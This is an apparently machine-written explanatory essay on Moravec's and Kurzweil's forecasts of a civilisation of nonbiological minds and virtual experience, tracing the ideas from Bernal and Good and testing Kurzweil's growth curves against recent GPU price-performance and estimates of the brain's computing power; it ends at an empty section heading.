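# Forecasts of a civilisation of nonbiological minds and virtual experience

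## What do these forecasts claim, and who made them?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. Since the late 1980s, several transhumanist writers, above all the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have forecast a civilisation in which machines do most of the thinking and people spend most of their lives in computer-generated surroundings. Kurzweil made both forecasts in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He wrote that the "bulk of our experiences will shift from real reality to virtual reality," and predicted that most of civilisation's intelligence would become nonbiological and, by the end of the century, trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. The title refers to his claim about history that technologies improve exponentially, and at a rising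 rate, because each stage builds the next.

Nonbiological intelligence means any thinking that manufactured hardware does, whether the hardware runs an AI that engineers designed, runs a copy of somebody's brain, or sits inside a living head and adds to what the neurons do. Kurzweil's forecast covers all three, so it is broader than a forecast about AI. He compares biological and nonbiological intelligence in calculations per second, and puts all living human brains together at about 10²⁶, a total that hardly changes while the machine total keeps growing. The forecast is therefore weaker than it looks in one respect, because machines could do most of the calculations without any one of them being cleverer than a person. Kurzweil also expects superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual field. That is a separate claim, and he grants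 that processing power alone will not produce such a mind.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Human Machine Merger*, the text of a talk he gave to the SIGGRAPH computer-graphics conference in July 2000, defines virtual reality broadly enough to count the telephone as a century-old form of it for the ear. He adds that an agreement made by telephone is still a real agreement, and he expects meetings in virtual places to be just as real. The most complete form he describes is full-immersion virtual reality, a computer-generated environment that supplies all the senses and responds to what the user does. Kurzweil would produce it with nanobots, hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, which would wait in the capillaries beside the nerve fibres that come from the sense organs. When the user wanted to enter a virtual place, the nanobots would block the real signals and send substitutes.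 They would also intercept the brain's commands to the limbs, keep the real limbs still and move a simulated body, a computed body through which a mind senses and acts in the virtual environment.

Neither forecast implies the other. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, describes robots that outdo people at every job while the people live on taxes from the robot companies, in nature reserves if they like. Machine minds surpass human ones in that forecast, but human life could stay as physical as people wish. Conversely, Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, describes a harness that need not contain anything more intelligent than its wearer. It controls everything the wearer sees, hears, feels and smells, and measures the wearer's every movement. He expected that "a few decades hence" people would spend more hours in remote and virtual realities than in their immediate surroundings, much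 as most people now spend more time indoors than out. In the "remote" hours, the harness would steer a robot in a real place, so his forecast of how people will spend most of their time is not quite the same as Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil connects the two forecasts through nanobots, which would supply sensory input and also link up by radio to form extra circuitry for memory and thought. Progress on such implants would count towards both forecasts, but progress in AI that needs no access to anyone's nerves counts directly only towards the one about intelligence.

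### From Bernal to Kurzweil

The forecast about intelligence is the older of the two. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal made a version of it in 1929, before electronic computers existed. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, he imagines a physiologist whose neck is broken or whose body has worn out, and who must choose between losing his body and his life. Surgeons put his brain in a short, rigid cylinder of fluid, supply it with fresh blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to telescopes, microphones and mechanical hands. Bernal thought this might become the regular second stage of life, after sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body.

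Bernal then argued that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can also connect one brain to another, and that several brains in lasting contact would become a compound mind that outlives its members. He also thought a synthetic apparatus could replace brain cells as they fail without breaking the continuity of consciousness. Eventually, the biological inheritance would dwindle to a curious relic. He called his account of the altered body a fable, but he gave his general scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of occurring. He set no date. His forecast doesn't include virtual reality, since his bottled brains observe real stars and real cells through better instruments than eyes.

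The idea of a machine that improves itself came out of early computing. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) identifies a forerunner in a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to runaway improvement. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

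In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec speculated about preserving a person while replacing every part of the body and brain with something artificial. His 1992 essay describes the steps in order, starting with people getting used to living through a virtual reality harness. As their senses dim with age, surgeons connect their sensory and motor nerves directly to the electronics, so they no longer need their sense organs, muscles or most of the body. Each person is then a brain in a vat, with rented robot bodies in real places and simulated bodies in artificial ones. When the brain begins to fail, electronic parts gradually replace it, until the personality is a pattern that can move between machines as a program does.

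Moravec called this process downloading. Most later writers use "uploading" to mean moving or copying a particular person's mind to a computer. The related term "brain emulation" means a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain does. An uploaded person and an AI are both software minds, meaning minds that run as programs. These ideas all assume what philosophers call substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on the organisation of its processes and not on the material that carries them out. Vinge (1993) reports in *Technological Singularity* that participants at an August 1992 workshop on building thinking machines generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, but agreed much less about how much computing a brain does.

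Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, delivered the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA. His contribution was to treat the separate routes as leading to one event, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and to estimate when it would happen. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen. Engineers might build a superhuman AI, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

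Kurzweil got his dates by plotting how much computing 1,000 dollars had bought from the 1890s onward and extending the curve. By his own account, he ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence, and found it hard to see any further. His later books and essays are largely an attempt to forecast what would follow. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that people conversing with it in text could not tell it from a human. The 2001 essay added the pair of claims about experience and intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept that year.

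### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" is older than these uses. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam, who recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress "approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, only very fast. Later authors use the word for at least three different things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

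One meaning of "singularity" is Good's intelligence explosion, although the passage usually quoted from him does not contain the word "singularity". It is a causal claim about machines that design better machines. It could come true without people merging with machines, and in principle somebody might foresee its results quite well.

Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction, a point where "our old models must be discarded". He thought a runaway of the kind Good described would bring it about, and he called superhuman intellect its essence. He compared the change to the rise of humankind among the animals. He thought science fiction writers had been the first to encounter this limit. They had once been able to set unimaginable futures millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable, and soon.

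Kurzweil writes that the singularity "has many faces" and calls the merger of biological and nonbiological intelligence the most significant. He says the growth rates stay finite and the curve has no break, though it looks like a rupture to people whose own minds are not speeding up. As an illustration, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, so that a year would be like a millennium to them. Their first project would be to make themselves even more intelligent.

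Kurzweil and Vinge disagree about how much anyone can predict about life after the singularity. If Vinge is right about the limit, nobody can say much about how minds will live then, and a forecast that they will spend their time in virtual reality is a guess. Kurzweil replies that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to make meaningful statements about that period. That may be so, but his argument supports broad statements better than detailed ones. His forecasts for the years before 2045 don't depend on who is right.

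Kurzweil has also used "singularity" in more than one sense. In the 2000 talk he mentioned that some people used it for the point when nonbiological thinking overtakes biological thinking, which he placed in the 2020s or around 2030. The 2045 date is for a later and larger change, so anyone comparing his dates has to check which event each one is for.

### What becomes of people

The three main authors differ sharply on the fate of human beings, and Moravec is the least sentimental. In his 1992 essay, most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network, where software minds work in exchange for memory and processing time. An uploaded human does badly there because it carries a simulated body and can handle data only when it is presented as objects such as books, coins or treasure chests, while the AIs handle the data directly. Moravec compares the human to someone in a deep diving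 suit among acrobatic dolphins. Economic pressure pushes the human to drop the body simulation, then to replace its inner mental processes with better ones bought from the AIs. The resulting mind, he writes, "could in no sense be considered any longer human". So the two forecasts conflict in his long run, because competition eventually eliminates life in a simulated body.

A year later, in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec described a protected life for people who remain human. Human voters keep control of Earth through taxes and through laws written into the software of the robot companies, and the whole "original-model human race" enjoys a long retirement. Its pleasures include virtual reality, which provides tribal lands that exist only in computers. Anyone who wants to become an unlimited machine must give up legal status as a human and leave the planet. Moravec expects that entities in space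 that fail to keep up with their neighbours will probably be eaten. Bernal had described a similar split in 1929, with the altered minds in space and the old humanity left on Earth in what might amount to a "human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants never notice.

Kurzweil's civilisation, by contrast, "will remain human". He argues that nonbiological intelligence should count as human because it derives entirely from a civilisation of humans and their machines. His disagreement with Moravec is therefore partly about the word "human". Both men expect minds that began as human to end up mostly or wholly machine, but Kurzweil decides whether they are still human by their descent, and Moravec by their resemblance to us. They also disagree about what will actually happen to people who don't change. Kurzweil expects the superhuman intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to these people,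 and adds that serving them would take up only a trivial part of the new intellectual power. That would make such care easy to provide, but would not by itself give the intelligences a reason to provide it, which is the problem that worries Vinge.

Vinge thought the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He named physical extinction as one possibility and was not sure it was the most frightening. He thought a posthuman world might still use human-level minds as components in devices, or as servants so one-sided that they would be considered mad today. He did not think amplifying people was clearly safer than building AI, since it could create "a rather sinister elite". Even in his best case, humans become their own successors and the human era ends. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, or after a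 few thousand years it becomes something like a repeating tape loop. Once it has grown enough, though, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit into ideas of good and evil.

### The dates, and what Kurzweil still maintains

*„Profetul” singularității*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, reports that Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps his main dates of 2029 for computers with human-level intelligence and 2045 for the singularity, by which time he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. He also predicts that by the end of the 2020s there will be lifelike simulations of particular people, built from the messages, photographs and videos they leave online. He was still making the same forecasts in 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). In the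 early 2030s, nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries and connect the cortex to computers in the cloud. Later, a digital brain could keep copying itself, so the person would survive the loss of the biological brain.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to build something similar to the nanobots he described in 2001. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes Subsense as a developer of brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the nervous system, write signals into it, or both. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," Kurzweil said at the announcement. Subsense plans to send charged nanoparticles up the nose and control them through a cap with magnetic coils. Like the nanobots, the particles would reach the brain without surgery, but they are not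 robots. The work is preclinical, with some experiments on mice.

He also still describes the merger as something human. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements from November, quotes him as saying that thinking machines "did not come from Mars". He says that people made them and expand who they are by doing so. In the same collection, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who undergoes too many changes may not remain the same person, so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their own lives.

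The table lists the main dated claims. Kurzweil gave fairly precise dates for the equipment needed for virtual life. His only date for when most experience would become virtual was the twenty-first century, which he gave in the subtitle of his SIGGRAPH talk.

| Author | Year of statement | What the author predicted | Date predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, quoted by Vinge | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Within the twentieth century |
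| Moravec | 1992 | People spend more time in remote and virtual realities than in their immediate surroundings | "A few decades hence" |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Moravec | 1993 | Robots with the general competence of human beings | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec | 1993 | Robot industries support a retired humanity | Around 2050 |
| Moravec | 1993 | Former humans and former companies spread through space as superintelligences | 2100 and beyond |
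| Kurzweil, quoted by RIA Novosti | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2000 | Full-immersion virtual reality for sight and hearing | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 2000 | Nonbiological thinking overtakes biological thinking | 2020s to about 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2000 | The bulk of human thinking is nonbiological | 2040 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 1,000 dollars buys the processing power of one human brain | About 2023 by his formula, about 2020 in his text |
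| Kurzweil | 2001 | Nanobots, and through them virtual reality for all the senses | 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 1,000 dollars buys the processing power of all human brains | 2049–2050 |
| Kurzweil, reported by Mediafax | 2005, repeated 2024 | The singularity | 2045 |
| Kurzweil, reported by RIA Novosti | 2026 | Nanobots connect the cortex to the cloud | Early 2030s |

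## Will cheap computers match the processing power of a brain?

Kurzweil measures both biological and nonbiological intelligence in calculations per second, so his forecast requires estimates of how much computing people can afford and how much a brain does. For the first, he plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the punched-card equipment of the 1890 US census. Price-performance here is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 constant dollars bought.

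The vertical scale of Kurzweil's graph is logarithmic, so each step up the page multiplies the speed by the same factor. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line, but Kurzweil's points bend upwards because, by his reading, the doubling time shortened. He puts it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. The curve covers five hardware technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but expected computing to keep growing.

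The bend doesn't depend on his particular 49 machines. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and got the same upward curve. In his data, the time needed for a thousandfold gain fell from 20 years to 10. He put the doubling time at two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The acceleration looks real for the twentieth century, but its cause and whether it would last are harder to settle.

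### The equations behind the curve

Kurzweil's explanation is that better computers help engineers to design still better ones. In his model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁ × W

He then assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. In the notation of calculus:

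dW/dt = C₂ × V = C₁ × C₂ × W

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest, grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. So this version of the model explains a straight line on the graph but not the bend.

To get the bend, Kurzweil adds N, the money people spend on computing. He assumes that N grows exponentially at a rate of its own, g, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing in use:

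dW/dt = C₁ × C₂ × N × W, where N = e^(gt)

The solution is a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially:

W = W₀ × exp[(C₁C₂/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

All of the acceleration comes from g. If spending stays constant, the model goes back to an ordinary exponential. (Kurzweil prints the solution as a constant raised to the power of t, with the result raised to the power of t again. That multiplies out to a constant raised to t², which grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. It seems to be a slip, since his equations do lead to the double exponential he describes.)

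The formula that he fits to the historical data has the right form:

calculations per second per 1,000 dollars = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about one calculation a day in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and would be about 0.9 in 2026. The acceleration is gradual, since the growth rate itself takes 57 years to double, but it makes a very large difference over a century.

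A double exponential still has a finite value at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares three ways a quantity A can grow. If its growth rate is proportional to A, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A), growth is doubly exponential, and if it is proportional to A raised to a power greater than one, A reaches infinity on a definite date. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil thought a rate proportional to A × log(A) was the most plausible, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg reached a similar result when he tried to fit a hyperbolic curve, the kind that reaches infinity, to Moravec's data. He reports in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that he found the growth to be "just superexponential".

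Recent spending on AI chips allows a rough test of the extra assumption. Sales figures from the research organisation Epoch AI add up to about 3.8 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2023 and 60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Spending grew about 2.7-fold a year, which in Kurzweil's model should have shortened the doubling time considerably. However, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year over the same period, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). That is slower than the one-year doubling time Kurzweil gave in 2001.

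Spending did grow exponentially, at least in this part of the market, but the predicted acceleration did not follow. The mistake was probably to assume that every extra dollar adds to knowledge in the same proportion. Most of the 60 billion dollars bought more copies of existing designs, and designers learn very little from the hundred-thousandth copy of a chip. Heavy demand can even lower price-performance for a while, since it lets the seller charge more. Epoch notes that Nvidia, which takes most of the money, earns a relatively high margin. Three years is a short test, though. Price-performance hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

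### Do growth curves flatten?

The best-known critic of Kurzweil's curves is the physicist Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting curves to growth. He objects that exponential growth in the real world is always the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially while food lasts, and then their numbers level off. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

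x = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, a sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date when x reaches half of M. While x is far below M, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so early data can't show how high the ceiling is. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) puts the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13 percent of the ceiling. At that point an exponential with the same early history would be only 15 percent higher than the S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis concludes that only about a tenfold increase remains after Kurzweil's knee.

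If the knee lay anywhere near 2001, that limit would already be wrong for price-performance. As shown below, 1,000 dollars buys roughly 40,000 times as many operations per second in 2026 as Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. Modis was mainly writing about the growth of complexity in general, which is much harder to measure. Still, the example exposes a weakness in his argument, because knowing that a ceiling exists is very little help in working out where it is.

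His criticism is stronger against Kurzweil's other evidence, the long list of turning points from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. Whoever compiles such a list may include many recent inventions, because they are well documented and seem important to people who use them every day, but give a billion years of bacterial evolution a single entry. The gaps will then shrink whether or not change has really sped up. Kurzweil answered a related complaint in his 2000 talk. He said that people can argue over whether the Web took four years or eight, but the plot looks much the same because cells took billions. His reply addresses errors in the dates but not bias in the choice of events.

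Modis uses such a list too. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of technological forecasting, reports that his early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis uses 28 milestones and assumes they are equally important. He calculates a complexity value from each of the 27 gaps between consecutive milestones, then fits both an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. The logistic curve passes its midpoint around 1990, which would mean that the fastest change is already over.

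Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic fit puts the next one around 2033, and he suggests that it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones are only weak evidence against the exponential, because Modis also decides what is important enough to be a milestone. A different judge might have counted the smartphone or deep learning. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) criticises Kurzweil for failing to verify data and estimate uncertainties, but the same criticism applies to fitting a logistic curve to hand-picked events.

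Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that another technology takes over before the old one's limit can stop the overall trend, so a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, gives vacuum tubes as an example. Engineers kept shrinking them through the 1950s until they could no longer make a smaller tube that held its vacuum. By then, transistors already had a niche in portable radios. Kurzweil argues that as a technology matures, money moves into research on its successor. He accepts that physics sets some final limit but places it beyond the twenty-first century.

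Moravec's history of the chip industry supports this reply. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers warned that miniaturisation would soon end. The features were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them, and chips would soon produce too much heat to remove. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered the voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. More warnings came in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres, when the worries included electrons tunnelling out of the transistors and factories that cost a billion dollars each. Moravec thought laboratories again had replacements ready, such as switches that work by the interference of electron waves.

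*Making AI Inevitable* reports Kurzweil's view that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. That seems right, so neither man can settle the disagreement by pointing to the general shape of growth. Kurzweil's reply shows how exponential growth could continue past the end of one technology, but it gives no reason why a successor must arrive on time or improve faster than the technology it replaces. He favoured three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes as the next technology, but the gains came from silicon chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, first for computer graphics and later for AI.

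### What a dollar has bought since 2001

Kurzweil's formula can be checked against graphics processors released after he published it. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts Epoch's data on 51 graphics processors. The best value in 2008 was about 5×10⁸ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar. FLOP/s is the standard measure of speed for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. For 1,000 dollars this comes to 5×10¹¹, slightly above the 3×10¹¹ in Kurzweil's formula, so the forecast was holding up seven years after he published it.

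By 2022 the best value was a little over 5×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, or 5×10¹³ for 1,000 dollars. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, or one doubling every 2.1 years. Kurzweil's formula rises about 16,000-fold over the same period, to 5×10¹⁵. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate stopped rising and fell back to roughly its 1950s level.

The comparison is approximate. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses theoretical peak speed for 32-bit numbers and counts only the purchase price, in 2024 dollars. AI programs mostly use shorter numbers, which chips process faster. Kurzweil said that his projections after 2000 assumed the kind of simple calculations that neural networks use, so it is fair to compare them with low-precision arithmetic.

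Epoch's series on AI chips allows for this by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the length of each number in bits. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives about 9×10¹⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 9×10¹³ for 1,000 dollars. If the trend of the previous three years held through 2026, 1,000 dollars would buy about 1.3×10¹⁴ by the end of the year. Rounding this to 10¹⁴ is precise enough for a comparison with brains.

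Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1×10¹⁷ for 2026, about a thousand times more than the hardware provides. The formula reaches 10¹⁴ between 2016 and 2017, so the hardware is about ten years behind it. The gap will widen as long as the hardware's doubling time stays near two years, because the formula's doubling time continues to shrink.

The 10¹⁴ figure is generous in some ways. It covers only the accelerator card, not the rest of the computer, and assumes that the chip runs at its peak speed. It also prices a 1,000-dollar share of a 26,000-dollar Nvidia H100, which nobody can buy separately. The figure is an average that depends mostly on Nvidia's prices. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about two and a half times as much per dollar, but that is based on what the chip costs Google, without the margin an outside buyer would pay. Using 8-bit numbers would double the figure. None of this changes the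 result by more than one or two doublings.

Electricity adds little to the price, but the hardware draws more power than a brain. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 70 watts, which costs around 60 dollars a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than price-performance. The V100, Nvidia's equivalent chip of 2017, performed about 1.25×10¹⁴ operations per second at 300 watts, so operations per watt rose about 3.4-fold in the five years before the H100, doubling roughly every 2.8 years.

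Memory has fallen further behind. Moravec thought that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, but the ratio has fallen since. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer of 2004, with El Capitan, one of the fastest machines of the 2020s. Processing speed rose about 42,400-fold between them and memory only 540-fold. Data transfer has lagged too. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall, and it often leaves processors idle while they wait for data.

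### How many operations per second is a brain?

The brain's processing power is harder to measure than the price of computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which expresses the computing capacity of civilisations in brain equivalents, uses a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one brain. It reports that estimates in the literature range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ because the question "has no canonical answer". Much of the disagreement is about what the computer has to reproduce.

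Moravec wanted a computer that gets the same results as a brain, using whatever programs are most efficient. He started with the retina because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying 1 million by 10 and by 100 gives 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

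Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3×10¹² general-purpose instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only that fraction of his brainpower to a problem as unnatural as chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent evidence for the fraction.

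Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample, because it is a thin, highly optimised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too low, but a smaller multiplier would lower it further, to between 10¹² and 10¹³. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because one neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of 50 with 50 connections each. He conceded that his estimate could be off in either direction. The retina might be unusually efficient because vision is so important, or evolution might have done better in parts of the brain that don't have to be transparent.

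Sandberg based his own estimate on the cortex. He grouped its neurons into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 cells and assumed that each column connects to about one percent of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

Kurzweil's method is similar, but he counts individual neurons. He multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, and gets 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he calls "conservatively high". The 200 is doubtful because he treats every connection as busy all the time, while neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second on average. With one calculation per signal, the same 10¹⁴ connections perform 1×10¹⁴ to 5×10¹⁴ calculations per second, close to Moravec's figure. So a large part of the gap between the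 two estimates depends on whether a connection counts as calculating when it carries no signal.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most thorough survey of such estimates, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform its tasks. The second scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. The third uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this is also an upper limit on the brain's operations per second. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only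 briefly, uses the amount of information that neurons send one another.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the first method, which suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of what would be sufficient with the right software, not of how much computing the brain actually does, and a better program might need less. Carlsmith warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, which is a large assumption given the memory wall.

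A brain emulation has to meet a stricter standard, because it must reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two versions. The simple one treats each neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming signals, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, models the flow of ions through the membrane of each, and lets synapses (the connections between neurons) strengthen or weaken over short periods. It updates everything 10,000 times a second. Simulating about 1.7×10¹⁴ synapses, with 8 operations for each one per update, takes nearly 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The neurons add only about 2 percent. In their summary, they round the total to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and give a memory requirement of 1 to 3 petabytes.

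Kurzweil had reached nearly the same number. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), his 2005 book gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for matching what each brain region does and about 10¹⁹ for modelling every component of the neurons. His main forecast date depends on the lower figure.

Even the detailed model leaves out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions and the glial cells that surround the neurons. It also leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so the emulated person could never learn anything new. A more realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, depending on how much biological detail matters. But a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the computation needed by a few orders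 of magnitude.

### What fraction of a brain does 1,000 dollars buy?

The table compares these estimates with the 10¹⁴ operations per second that $1,000 buys in 2026. The last column assumes that price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| Estimate | What the computer must do | Operations per second | What 1,000 dollars buys in 2026 | When 1,000 dollars buys a whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
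| Moravec | The brain's tasks, with efficient programs | 10¹⁴ | One brain | Already |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | The brain's tasks | 10¹⁵ | 1/10 | About 2032 |
| Sandberg, in the *Peer Commentary* | One instruction for each signal between columns | 10¹⁶ | 1/100 | About 2037 |
| Kurzweil | 200 calculations per second for each connection | 2×10¹⁶ | 1/200 | About 2039 |
| Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | The brain's tasks | 10¹⁷ | 1/1,000 | About 2043 |
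| Zanichelli and colleagues, detailed model | The activity of every neuron and synapse | 1.4×10¹⁹ | 1/140,000 | About 2055 |

Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would match his estimate of the brain's processing power in the 2020s, and by this count they have. Kurzweil's estimate is higher. By Kurzweil's formula, 1,000 dollars would buy that much processing power in about 2023, but at the measured pace it will do so around 2039.

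Kurzweil argued that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate shift the date by only "a relatively small number of years". This is true on his accelerating curve, but the shift is larger on the measured one. Moravec's estimate and the estimate for a detailed emulation differ by about 17 doublings, which take 17 years at one doubling a year and 34 years at one every two years. Uncertainty about the brain therefore affects the date more than most disagreements about chips do.

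The bottom row is also less certain than the others. Peak speeds on AI chips assume the program multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, but a simulated brain is sparse and irregular. An H100 can do about 1.3×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second on sparse, irregular work, roughly an eighth of its peak. At that speed, the fraction for the detailed model drops to about one millionth. Updating synapses only when signals arrive would make up for that loss and perhaps much more, but the advantage shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

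The result for memory is worse than any row of the table. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 1,000 dollars' worth of H100 holds about 3 gigabytes, around one thirty-thousandth of what he thought a brain needs. Disks store data far more cheaply but can't deliver it quickly enough. By Moravec's figure for speed, 1,000 dollars buys a brain's worth of arithmetic in 2026, but not enough fast memory to run a program the size of a brain.

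### What the hardware leaves out

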